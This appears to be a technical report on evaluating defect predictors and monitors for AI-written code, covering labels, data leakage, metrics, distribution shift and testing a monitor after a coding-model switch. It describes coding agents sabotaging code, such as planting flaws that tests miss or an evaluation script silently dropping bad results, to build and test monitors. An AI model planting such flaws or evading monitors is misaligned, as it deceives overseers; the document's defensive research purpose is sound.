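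Asking models to look harder helped some of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to consider edge cases, its combined score rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, and it completed only slightly fewer tasks. The same request lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score from 17.0% to 13.7%. Claude Opus 5 reached 35.9% after reviewing its own work, but its share of completed tasks fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of its extra repairs broke its earlier work.

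### Labels for AI-written code

People who build code monitors can't wait years for bug reports, so they need labels sooner. They can run tests, ask another model to judge the code, or instruct a model to sabotage the code and record that instruction as the label.

*Test results* show whether the code does what somebody thought to check. In Foresight-SWE, only about a quarter of the solutions that passed the task's tests (14.8 / 60.7) also passed the tests for the later defect. A data set that labeled every passing solution clean would have mislabeled the other three-quarters. The share of wrong labels would be lower in ordinary work, where fewer tasks contain a trap, but code with flaws that nobody tested for would still be labeled clean. Tests can also fail correct code, for example by requiring an exact error message that the task never specified. Patel's team screened out pairs with such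 tests.

Tests are even less reliable as labels for sabotage, because a sabotaging agent can read them and put a flaw in code they don't cover. For example, an evaluation script that silently drops the worst results would pass any test that checks only whether it runs. Whoever chooses the labels must also decide whether a failed attempt to cheat the tests counts as a bad case.

*Verdicts by another model* are inexpensive and immediate, and they can cover flaws that no test reaches. They record whether that model rates a change as bad, based on the information it is given. Requiring three matching verdicts, as Nam and colleagues did, removes cases where the model's verdicts are inconsistent, but not mistakes it makes every time.

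The model in that study could read the developers' explanations of why they had reverted a change. About half of the candidate changes were dropped, mostly because the explanation gave too little detail. A model judging an agent's new work has no such explanation, only the agent's own account of what it did. A monitor trained on that model's labels will tend to miss whatever the model misses, and if the same model also labels the test cases, the monitor's score won't reflect those misses.

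With *sabotage on instruction*, researchers don't have to guess at intent, because they tell a model to plant a flaw in some runs and to work honestly in others. But a model may plant a flaw that does no harm, and an honest run may contain a serious accidental bug. Researchers can check for the first problem the way Patel's team checked its pairs, by requiring a hidden test that the honest version passes and the sabotaged version fails.

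It is harder to know whether the planted flaws resemble real ones. An agent ordered to sabotage code may choose and hide flaws differently from an agent that sabotages it for its own reasons, and researchers have few confirmed cases of the second kind to compare. Higo's team states that its artificial histories have the same limit. Researchers can use them to find which conditions make a tool fail, but not to measure how accurate the tool is on real projects or how often each condition occurs.

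Those histories also show that a total score on constructed cases can be a poor guide to how a tool works. PyDriller, a widely available SZZ tool, got 161 of the 279 right. A rule that always blamed the second commit got 160. Both were right on only 97, so PyDriller was doing something different from the rule, but the totals don't show that. A monitor's results on planted sabotage need a breakdown by type of flaw for the same reason.

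### Predicting which defects escape

A team deciding what to review by hand may not need to know which changes are defective, since its tests will catch many of the defects anyway. De Rosa and Liguori (2026), in *Will It Break in Production?*, propose a different target: the chance that a defect, once it is in the code, gets past every check before release. The risk that matters to the team is then a product:

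chance of a defect in production = chance of a defect × chance that it escapes

Suppose one change has a 30% chance of containing a bug, and the tests would miss such a bug 5% of the time. The chance that the change contains a bug the tests miss is then 1.5%. For another change with a 5% chance of containing a bug, which the tests would miss 60% of the time, it is 3%. An ordinary defect predictor would rank the first change higher for review, though the second is twice as likely to cause a problem after release.

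Predicting whether a bug will escape into a release requires its own labels. De Rosa and Liguori took escaped defects from an existing collection of bugs in released Python software. For the others, they wrote a rule based on each project's history. A bug counts as caught in time if its report predates the first stable release, and as escaped if the report mentions a released version. The rule labels many of the remaining bugs using weaker clues, such as whether the reporter had ever contributed to the project, and leaves out the rest. It agreed with the researchers' own judgment in about 95% of 400 cases.

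They tested their predictors on 505 defects, of which 284 had escaped. Models trained on measures of the code and its history found 85% to 90% of the escaped defects, with an F1 of 0.71 to 0.73. Calling every defect escaped would have given about the same F1, 0.72. The reported figures imply a precision of about 0.6, against a base rate of 0.56. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model working from the code alone, also reached an F1 of 0.72, by labeling nearly every defect as escaped. It gave that label to 280 of the 284 escaped defects and to 211 of the 221 others, so its verdicts would have been almost useless as labels for learning which defects escape.

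The labeling rule may also have made the task easier for the trained models. It counts bugs from before the first stable release as caught in time, and the age of the code was among the models' most useful measures, so a model could score well partly by recognizing young code.

The choice of target is still sensible, and it carries over to code monitors. If engineers see an agent's change only after it has passed the tests and an automated reviewer, the useful bad cases for training and evaluating the monitor are those that would have passed both. The data set could leave out planted sabotage that fails the ordinary tests, since the monitor would never need to catch it.

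## How test scores came to mislead

Even with correct labels, a detector can score higher in testing than it will in use. The usual cause is *leakage*, where the training or test data contain information that the detector would not have in use. In other cases, the score is calculated correctly but is a poor measure of whether the detector is useful. Defect prediction researchers have found both problems in their field's published work, and correcting them sometimes removed most of the apparent skill.

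### Test cases that were also in the training data

Researchers often test a predictor by *ten-fold cross-validation*. They split the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. If the data contain two copies of a record, one can end up in training and the other in the test, where the predictor can get it right just by memorizing the first.

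The NASA data sets, which became a standard test bed after 2007, had many such copies. For *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* (2011), Gray, Bowes and colleagues cleaned all 13 sets and had to discard between 6% and 90% of the recorded values in each. Repeated records accounted for most of the loss. For *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics* (2012), Gray ran the usual cross-validation on the uncleaned data and counted how many test records also appeared in the training data. The average was 91% in the largest set, which describes 17,186 pieces of code, and 84% and 82% in two others.

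To test how duplicate rows affect accuracy, Gray generated 1,000 rows of ten random numbers and gave half of the rows one label and half the other. The numbers had no connection to the labels, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, got 48% right. Duplicating a quarter of the rows raised accuracy to 67%, and duplicating all of them raised it to 95%. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that keeps only a summary of each class, gained much less because it can't memorize individual rows.

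Some NASA records were also impossible. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, found code with a recorded length of 1.1 lines. In one set, 4,841 of the 9,466 pieces of code were recorded as having no lines. Two public versions of the data didn't match. One set had 984 identical records in one version and 4,621 in the other. Shepperd's team looked at four experiments on these data that the field's leading journal had published since 2007. None reported removing duplicates, including one that Shepperd and Song had worked on. The team published cleaning rules, but *The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* reports that erroneous records remained after researchers applied the rules.

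Shepperd's team doesn't think duplicates are always a mistake. A real program can contain dozens of tiny functions that only return a stored value, all with the same measurements. If a company will use its predictor on that same program, more such functions will keep appearing, and the predictor can legitimately use memorized examples to classify them. Deleting the duplicates would make the test harder than the predictor's actual task. Gray accepts that some copies may be genuine, but wants researchers to distinguish performance on seen cases from performance on unseen ones. Researchers could satisfy both sides by reporting both scores.

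Menzies questions whether these data faults matter much. He points out that Shepperd's team never tested whether having more of them makes predictors worse. His own group injected increasing amounts of them into defect data, and the predictors' performance stayed flat, which he calls "really strange".

Menzies's result is good evidence that simple predictors can tolerate dirty data. It doesn't show that their test scores were right, because a score on a contaminated test can stay flat and still be wrong. The effect of copies also depends on how well the model can memorize, as the random forest and naive Bayes results show. Code monitors built on large language models can memorize far more than either, so their developers have more reason to worry about copies than Menzies did.

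### Training on the future

A random split also ignores dates. Suppose the payments company tests a predictor on change A, which introduced the faulty approval rule on January 10. The training data could include change C, the repair from April 12, so the predictor would have been trained on the fix for the bug it is supposed to predict.

Labels can also include information from after the training date. In training data from March 1, change A would be labeled clean, because nobody reported the bug until April 3. If researchers sort the changes by date but use today's labels, the predictor still trains on information that nobody had in March. In a realistic test, researchers therefore choose a cut-off date, train the predictor only on the changes and labels that existed on that date, and test it only on later changes.

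Which model scores better can depend on whether the test takes dates into account. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the model with 14 measures did worse than a line count, but only on changes made after the training period. A test that ignored dates would have shown no difference between the two.

### An input that contained the answer

Static analysis tools such as FindBugs check code against a list of suspicious patterns and warn about each match. Most warnings are false alarms, or at least ones developers choose to ignore, so researchers have trained models to pick out the warnings worth acting on. One group selected 23 measures that became known as the "golden features". Later studies using these features reached a recall of up to 96%, a precision of up to 98% and an AUC above 0.99.

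Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) wanted to know why the golden features worked so well. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, they reproduced the results on nine Java projects and then read the program that computed the features.

The labels in these studies came from the future, as labels usually must. A warning counted as worth acting on if it had disappeared two years later while the file was still there. But five of the golden features used the same future labels. One of them was calculated for each file as:

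(warnings worth acting on − false alarms) / all warnings in the file

The count included the warning that the model was supposed to classify. If a file had only one warning, the measure was therefore the same as the label, +1 if the warning was worth acting on and −1 if it was a false alarm. In files with more warnings, the measure still largely revealed the label, because warnings in the same file tend to have the same label.

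The data also contained duplicates. The training set listed all the warnings in each project on one date, and the test set listed all the warnings on a second date up to six months later. A warning that was still open on the second date appeared in both sets with the same label. Kang and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.75 with a rule that just copied the label of a training warning with the same class name and bug pattern.

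They then removed the two faults separately and together:

| Version of the experiment | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.88 |
| Without duplicates | 0.90 |
| Without the five leaking measures | 0.38 |
| Without either | 0.31 |
| Without duplicates, leaking measures recalculated from past data only | 0.38 |

Because the leaking measures alone could produce a high score, someone who found only the duplicates would have removed them, seen the score rise slightly and concluded that the result was sound.

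The last row is the fairest test of the original idea, because a model in real use could use the outcomes of earlier warnings in the same file. On the eight projects where Kang and colleagues could run this version, flagging every warning gave an F1 of 0.43, better than the trained model's 0.38. The model's AUC was slightly above 0.5, so it did rank warnings a little better than chance.

Even that result depended on how long the researchers waited before assigning the labels. When they looked four years ahead instead of two, more of the warnings had disappeared, and the model's mean F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.57. On one project, the Derby database, F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.72. Flagging everything still scored higher than the model on average, with its mean F1 rising from 0.43 to 0.67.

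A code monitor could easily end up with an input like this. Suppose the company with the customer database gives its monitor the share of changes in each agent session that engineers rejected. If someone calculates that share from the finished records, it includes the engineers' decision on the change the monitor is scoring. If the session has only one change, the share is identical to the label. When the monitor runs live, the engineers haven't decided yet, so the input is missing or zero.

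### From 68% to 3%

The best-known correction of this kind concerns vulnerability detectors, which predict whether a function contains a security weakness. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the data sets that researchers used to train and test these detectors, including the popular BigVul.

BigVul labels a function vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But fixes often tidy up surrounding code too, and in an earlier manual check, only 25% of a sample of functions labeled vulnerable actually were. About 13% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of training examples. The split was random, so functions that one commit had repaired in the same way could appear in both the training and test sets.

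Ding's team built a replacement, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They counted a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In manual checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. The team removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They put the oldest 80% of the data in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set.

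They trained StarCoder2, a code language model with seven billion parameters, on each data set. The last column below gives its recall when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Recall at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68% | 31% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3% | 3% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18% | 10% |

The usually quoted figures, 68% and 3%, are the first two F1 scores. The 3% is for a model trained on BigVul's bad labels, so the 18% is a fairer estimate of what StarCoder2 could do with good data. F1 also falls when vulnerable functions are rarer, and they make up only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, a lower share than in BigVul. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, and it still fell by two-thirds between the first row and the last. The old test therefore greatly overstated the model's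 performance, though by less than the drop from 68% to 3% suggests.

Ding's team fixed the labels, the copies and the dates at once, so it is unclear which fault inflated scores the most. There were too few exact copies to explain the whole fall in scores. BigVul's labels and its random split may have inflated scores in combination, because a model could learn to recognize functions from a particular commit, whether or not they were vulnerable, and get credit for it.

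PrimeVul also includes a stricter test that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two share at least 80% of their text. To get a pair right, a model must flag the vulnerable function but not the repaired one. StarCoder2 did this for 2% of pairs and labeled both functions harmless in 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 13% of pairs right, while random guessing got 23%.

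GPT-4 was not really worse than guessing, though. It gave both functions the same label, usually "vulnerable", in 79% of pairs, whereas random guessing would give them different labels in half of the pairs. When GPT-4 did label them differently, it correctly identified the vulnerable one about 61% of the time, so it could apparently tell the versions apart slightly better than chance.

Later models trained for the task did little better. *CleanVul (2024)* reports accuracies of 52% to 54% for fine-tuned models on a balanced set of PrimeVul functions, where guessing would get 50%. Their F1 scores were 56% to 61%, below the 67% that flagging every function would have scored. *VulInstruct (2025)* still describes the pairs as particularly hard for leading language models. These results come from much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the tests than about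 what current models can find.

Date-ordered splits don't prevent one form of leakage in newer models. A language model's original training data may include the test cases and public reports about them, even before anyone trains it as a detector. *JavaVulBench (2026)*, a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, checks for this by comparing the date of each test case with the date when the model's original training data ended. The small models' data, from 2019 to 2022, was too old to include any of the test cases. For the most capable models, up to 59% of the cases were old enough to have been in the training data.

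The four strongest of those models all had a higher F1 on the cases they could not have seen, where one would expect them to do worse. Perhaps the older cases were harder. The comparison used only 200 functions, and a model may not have memorized a case even if the case was old enough. *JavaVulBench* asks its users to report both scores, which takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether there is a gap.

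### How the choice of measure changes the winner

F1 takes no account of how many good cases a detector correctly left alone. The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. With TP for bad cases flagged, FN for bad cases missed, FP for good cases flagged and TN for good cases passed:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

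It is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro's habit of labeling nearly every defect as escaped, in the study by De Rosa and Liguori, shows why this can matter. The table compares it with an invented detector that is more selective:

| Detector | Escaped defects flagged (of 284) | Other defects flagged (of 221) | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
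| Gemini 3 Pro | 280 | 211 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Invented detector | 170 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Gemini has a higher F1 than the invented detector but a much lower MCC. Most teams would prefer the invented detector, because its flags separate the two groups and Gemini's barely do.

F1 was misleading here because more than half of the cases were positive. If p is the fraction of cases that are positive, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.67 when half of the cases are positive and 0.02 when 1% are. An F1 of 0.65 is therefore slightly worse than flagging everything in the first case and far better in the second. Researchers who test a code monitor on equal numbers of honest and sabotaged changes are in the range where F1 misleads most.

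When bad cases are very rare, the choice between F1 and MCC matters less. Almost all good cases are then true negatives, so MCC comes close to √(precision × recall), which is usually not far from F1. Neither score measures how many bad changes a team would catch with the number of false alarms it can handle.

Limiting false alarms can also change how models rank. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of the five models that Ding's team trained, 68.3% against 67.3% for CodeGen2.5. But when the team allowed each model to flag 0.5% of harmless functions, CodeGen2.5 caught 38% of the vulnerable ones and StarCoder2 only 31%. The F1 scores were based on cut-offs that nobody had chosen with reviewers in mind.

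Defect researchers have known about F1's weaknesses for years, and most still use it. *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 of 97 recent papers on classifiers used F1 and 17 used MCC. It also cites a review by Yao and Shepperd in which 16 of 33 studies contained at least one result worse than guessing. Readers can recognize such a result from a negative MCC or an AUC below 0.5, but not from F1.

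### Does the result depend on who ran the test?

Two groups can test the same method and reach different conclusions because they have so many choices of data, measures and procedures. In 2014, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall combined results from many defect prediction studies and found that the research group explained far more of the variation in results than the learning method did. They suspected researcher bias, which can include honest differences in skill or a habit of tuning one's favorite method more carefully than the others.

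Tantithamthavorn and colleagues replied that the effect of the research group was hard to separate from other factors, because groups tend to reuse the same data sets and kinds of measures. Suppose one group always works with static measures of NASA code and another always with the change history of Eclipse. If the second group reports higher scores, the reason could be its people, its data or its measures, and no statistical method can separate them when they always occur together. To find out, each group would have to run its methods on the other's data.

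The reply weakens the case for blaming researchers, but not the finding that the learning method explained little of the variation in scores. Either way, the conditions of an experiment affected the score more than the algorithm being tested did. A monitor with an AUC of 0.95 in one laboratory's paper may therefore be no better than one with an AUC of 0.85 in another's. Comparing them requires running both on the same cases.

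The 2026 audit found that poor practice is still common. Destefanis and colleagues estimated that about 1,585 papers with defect prediction experiments appeared between 2019 and 2023. They drew a random sample of 101, and two people checked each paper for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The number of problems did not fall over the five years, and papers with fewer problems were hardly more likely to be cited.

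Some of these problems don't make a result wrong. Reporting accounted for 208 of the 427 problems. For example, 82 papers didn't link to their code and 50 were behind a paywall. The other 219 problems concerned the experiment. In 43 papers, there was no way to tell whether the predictor had beaten guessing, and 31 had no test on held-out cases or didn't make clear whether they had one.

Eighteen papers ran several significance tests without correcting for how many they ran. The median paper that used significance tests ran 24 of them. Even if the predictors did not really differ, 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 71% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

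The audit probably understates how many scores were too high. It checked whether a paper had tested its predictor on held-out cases, but not whether those cases duplicated or predated the training cases. The golden-features studies would have passed that check.

### A test protocol for a code monitor

A team can avoid most of these mistakes by deciding on its procedure before it looks at any scores. For a code monitor, it could look like this:

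| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a cut-off date. Train on changes and labels that existed by then, and test on later ones. | Training on the future |
| 2. Keep all attempts at the same task on one side of the split. Remove copies that differ only in formatting, or report results on seen and unseen cases separately. | Counting memory as detection |
| 3. For every input, write down when its value becomes known. Exclude anything that depends on the review of the change being scored. | Inputs that contain the label |
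| 4. Report a separate score for cases newer than the underlying model's training data. | Credit for test cases the model has already read |
| 5. Include pairs of honest and sabotaged changes that differ in only a few lines. | Credit for surface cues such as length or topic |
| 6. Run simple rules on the same cases: flag everything, sort by lines added, copy the label of the most similar training case. | Mistaking an easy test for a good monitor |
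| 7. Fix the false-positive rate in advance and report recall at that rate, with the full confusion matrix. | Choosing the measure that favors one's own monitor |
| 8. Repeat any random steps, report how much the results vary, and correct for the number of comparisons. | Mistaking luck for a real difference |

The third step takes the most care because a leaking input can look reasonable. A useful check is to train the monitor on one input at a time. If a monitor trained on a single input scores nearly as well as one trained on all of them, someone should find out how that input got into the data.

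Cleaning a test set also makes it smaller. When Kang and colleagues removed the duplicates, the number of test warnings fell from 15,695 to 2,615, and one project had only four left. Planted sabotage takes a lot of work to make and check, so a team might have just 20 good cases. If its monitor catches 12 of them, recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%, so another monitor that catches 14 is not clearly better.

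## Whether a detector works on new projects, new periods and new authors

A clean test measures how well a detector works on code similar to the test code. But teams also train a detector on one project and use it on another, leave it running for years, or switch to a coding agent that didn't exist when they trained it. These changes cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases in the detector's training data and those it scores in use. Defect prediction researchers have tested shifts between projects and over time many times. The evidence on AI as a new author is recent and mostly indirect.

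### From one project to another

A new project has no record of past bugs, so its team may want to borrow a predictor from elsewhere. Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction* describes a 2009 study in which Zimmermann and four colleagues tested how often this worked. They used 28 data sets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, Eclipse and SQL Server, with measures of churn, complexity and earlier bugs. They trained a predictor on one data set, tested it on another, and repeated this for all 622 valid combinations. A prediction counted as a success if its precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 predictions (3.4%) met that standard.

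The standard was hard to meet, though. Zimmermann also lists six within-project predictors from earlier work at Microsoft, and only two of them exceeded 0.75 on both precision and recall. So 3.4% should perhaps be compared with a third rather than 100%, but the drop is still very large.

The results also depended on which project was used for training. A predictor trained on Firefox worked well on Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04 on Firefox. For every 100 defective parts of Firefox, it flagged about seven parts, about four of which were defective. Both programs are web browsers of similar size, and Zimmermann left the reason for the difference open. The Internet Explorer predictor may have ranked Firefox's code fairly well but given nearly all of it scores below the cut-off.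 Precision and recall at a single cut-off can't rule that out.

The team also couldn't find a simple rule for choosing which project to train on. Training on a system from the same domain, such as another browser, was associated with higher accuracy but not with higher precision or recall.

*Predicting Defects in SAP Java Code* (Holschuh, Päuser and colleagues, 2009) found the same problem within one company. The researchers computed 78 measures of the code in SAP's Java system, which consisted of several hundred projects, then trained predictors on one version and tested them on the next. They measured what share of the most defect-prone fifth of packages (groups of related Java files) each predictor placed in its own top fifth. Guessing would find 20%. A predictor for the whole system found 55%, and one for a single project found 64%. In a second test over a shorter period, the figures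 were 47% and 53%.

The team argued that bugs depend on things the code doesn't record. Thorough testing removes bugs without making a package any shorter or simpler, so two packages with identical measures can have very different numbers of bugs. A predictor trained on both gets the same inputs with conflicting labels. A code monitor could have the same problem if one team's tests catch most careless edits to permission checks and another team has hardly any tests.

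Packages that first appeared in the new version were even harder to predict. The predictor put about half of the worst fifth in its predicted worst fifth, but it could barely order the packages within that group. The rank correlation was at most 0.2, where 1 is a perfect order and about 0 is a random one. Holschuh's team concluded that reliable predictions for new components were unlikely.

### Training on the nearest cases

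A team with no data of its own can still choose which outside data to train on. In *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, Turhan, Menzies and colleagues (2009) first tested outside data without selecting from it. For each of seven NASA projects, they trained one predictor on the project's own data and another on all the data from the other six. Using outside data raised median recall from 75% to 97%, but also raised the median false-positive rate from 29% to 64%. They showed these results to five groups of users, none of whom could accept so many false alarms.

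Turhan's team suspected that the outside data contained too much irrelevant code, since the measures of a complicated search algorithm say little about a function that adds up a column. Their remedy, *nearest-neighbor filtering*, works like this:

1. Compute the same measures for every function in the new project and in the outside data. The NASA projects had 19 measures in common.
2. For each new function, calculate its distance to every outside function: d = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two functions' values on measure i.
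3. Keep the ten closest outside functions.
4. Pool the functions kept for all the new ones and remove repeats.
5. Train the predictor on this pool.

Suppose the only measures are length and complexity, and a new function has 40 lines and a complexity of 6. An outside function with 43 lines and a complexity of 10 is at a distance of √(3² + 4²) = 5. One with 400 lines and a complexity of 60 is at a distance of 364, so the filter would almost certainly leave it out.

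On CM1, the software for a spacecraft instrument, filtering reduced the false-positive rate from 91% to 33% and recall from 94% to 82%. CM1 has 498 functions, of which about 49 are defective. At those rates, the unfiltered predictor would flag 46 defective functions and 409 clean ones. Its recall is high because it flags nearly every function, and its precision is 10%, the same as the base rate. The filtered predictor would flag 40 defective functions and 148 clean ones, which doubles the precision to 21%.

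Across the projects, filtered outside data worked almost as well as a project's own data. Turhan and colleagues therefore recommend the filter as a temporary measure. A company can start with filtered data, record its defects for a few months and then switch to its own data.

The filter needs no labels from the new project, which makes it easy to use but also limits it. It corrects for differences in the kinds of code two projects contain, but not for the difference Holschuh's team described, where similar code has more bugs in one project than in another.

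### Counting the cost of inspection

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu (2012), in *Recalling the “imprecision” of cross-project defect prediction*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that predictors trained on other projects were competitive with local ones once the evaluation accounted for the effort of inspecting code. This makes sense if reviewers work down a ranked list until they run out of time, because then only the order of the list matters, and a cut-off that suits the old project but not the new one does no harm. The Internet Explorer predictor might have looked much better by that standard.

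Later benchmarks were less encouraging. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) replicated 24 methods. Turhan's filter was nearly always among the best, but predictions seldom reached 0.75 on precision, recall and accuracy, and the researchers judged the methods not yet good enough for practice. In *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, Herbold (2018) compared 26 methods by cost and found that treating all code as defective was cheaper on average than using them. A team that can read only a fifth of its code can't treat all of it as defective, so the result doesn't refute the favorable reading, but a team should work out its own costs before assuming that a borrowed predictor will save money.

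### How predictors age

A predictor can also become less accurate on the project it was trained on. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018), McIntosh and Kamei studied just-in-time predictors on two fast-moving open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. A year after training, the predictors were considerably worse at ranking changes by risk. The importance of measures such as change size and author experience also fluctuated, so weights learned in one period could be wrong for the next. McIntosh and Kamei advised retraining on changes from the last three months.

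The SAP data show a similar shift in where defects occur. Holschuh and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.45 to 0.47 between the number of defects in each package in one version and the number in the next. For individual classes, it was 0.31 to 0.41. A list of the packages with the most defects in one version would therefore have been a mediocre guide to the worst packages in the next.

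However, frequent retraining conflicts with verification latency, the delay before a defective change is identified. If defects were repaired as slowly as in the pairs Patel's team collected, at least half of the defective changes from the last three months would still be labelled clean. Test results come sooner but miss some defects, so no retraining schedule avoids both problems.

### AI as a new author

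Most defect predictors were trained on human-written code. Whether they still work on AI-written code depends partly on whether AI makes the same kinds of mistakes. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples from human developers, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models wrote their code from descriptions of the human-written functions. The researchers ran static analysis tools on all the code and sorted the warnings by type.

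The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive. It was nearly seven lines shorter on average, with more unused variables and leftover debugging code. The human code had more complicated control flow and more faulty error handling. In Python, the models averaged about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human developers, but in Java they averaged about 22,000 more. They produced more samples with security weaknesses in both languages.

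These "defects" are warnings, not confirmed bugs. One of the Java rules flags any method with too many branches, so longer and more complicated code gets more warnings whether or not it works. The human functions also came from real projects, while the models wrote theirs in isolation. The study is therefore better evidence that human and AI code look different than it is evidence that one is more reliable.

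A predictor that relies on size can misjudge code that differs only in appearance. In the two-measure formula for the payments team, halving the number of lines divides the predicted odds of a bug by 1.4, even if the shorter code is just as likely to be wrong. An agent's whole commits may instead raise the score, because Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than purely human ones. Both effects are inferences from how the formula works, since neither study tested a defect predictor on AI-written code.

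AI models also make some mistakes that experienced programmers rarely make. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and attribute a substantial share of the bugs to hallucination, where a model invents something such as a library that doesn't exist. In *From Observation to Explanation*, Rahman (2026) summarizes a test of seven models on 400 real Python classes, where three types of error accounted for 84% of failures. One of them, AttributeError, occurs when code refers to a part of an object that isn't there. A program usually stops with an error when it reaches such a line, so ordinary tests should catch many of these mistakes without a monitor. Failures to handle edge cases are harder to catch with ordinary tests, and people make those mistakes too.

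### Does AI-written code last as long?

Researchers have also compared how long human-written and agent-written code survives before someone modifies it, with conflicting results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite one study in which human lines lasted longer than those of every agent, and another that found no significant difference. To find out why, they followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and ran 88 versions of the analysis.

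The team measured survival with a *hazard ratio*, which is the rate at which people or agents modify still-untouched agent lines, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, agent code lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would produce. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the statistical method. When the team compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent, Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That number fell to 3 when the team allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, which was no more than it got after shuffling the labels at random.

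The second method is more believable. A developer who reorganizes one repository and rewrites 5,000 lines in an afternoon has made one decision about one project, so those lines shouldn't count as 5,000 pieces of evidence about the author. And when the team compared Devin's code only with human code in the same repositories, they found no difference in any version of the analysis.

The reasons for modifying agent code are just as easy to misjudge. Rahman's earlier summary reported that 49% of modifications to autonomous agents' code were corrections, against 38% for human code. In the later study, a difference in reasons appeared for Devin only when keyword rules classified the commits. Those rules agreed poorly with human judgments, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The higher share of corrections for agent code may therefore have been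 an artifact of the classifier.

Survival is a weak measure of quality because unused code can survive simply because nobody repairs it. The study is more useful as a warning about comparing authors. An agent may work mainly on young projects, where all code changes quickly, and a comparison across projects would then wrongly attribute those changes to the agent. A test of whether a monitor works on a new author should keep the project and the task the same.

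### Replacing the coding model

A company's coding model can change overnight, whereas its programmers usually change a few at a time. If the model writes most of the company's code, most of the code the monitor checks will then come from a new author. None of these studies involved replacing a coding model while a monitor was running, so what follows is inference, but several findings suggest that it isn't safe to assume one model's code is representative of another's.

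Rahman's summary includes detectors of AI authorship, trained separately for each model on simple measures of structure. For single functions, the AUC was 0.96 for GPT-3.5 but about 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. The ratio of comments to code was the most widely useful measure, but older models wrote fewer comments relative to code than people do, while newer ones wrote more. A detector that had learned to associate sparse comments with AI would therefore do worse than chance on the newer models. Rahman also cites work in which authorship detectors reached an F1 of up to 82% on the data set they were developed on and 43% to 47% on others.

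Identifying a program's author is a different task from predicting its defects, but models also differ in the flaws they produce. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) counted warnings about unused arguments in Python and found 32,992 in code by an OpenAI GPT model and 213,264 in code by Qwen. These are totals, so they also depend on how much code each model wrote. A model's general ability may not predict its flaws well. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate on unit tests and the number of quality and security problems in its passing solutions.

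A better coding model can make a detector look worse to reviewers even when the detector works exactly as before. The detector in the first confusion matrix had a precision of 40% when 100 of 1,000 changes were defective. If a new model halves the number of defective changes while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the detector flags 30 defective changes and 95 clean ones, and its precision falls to 24%.

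The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the new model writes shorter changes and the monitor gives them lower scores. The number of alarms falls, and the team may conclude that the new model is safer. But the team can't tell from the number of alarms whether it fell because the model is safer or because its changes are shorter.

### Testing the monitor on the new model

To find out, the team needs cases from the new model where it knows the answer. It could run this test before the switch:

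1. **Repeat old tasks.** Give the new model tasks that the old model has already done, starting from the same version of the code. Differences in the results then come from the model, not from the project or the task.
2. **Score both sets of changes with the monitor as it is.** Keep the old cut-off. Compare how many changes it flags from each model.
3. **Add known bad changes from both models.** Some can be honest failures on tasks with hidden tests for a later defect, like those in Foresight-SWE. Others can be sabotage on instruction, each with an honest version of the same task. Check that every planted flaw does harm.
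4. **Compare recall, false-positive rate and AUC.** Run the count of added lines on the same cases, so that a change in length doesn't pass for a change in skill.

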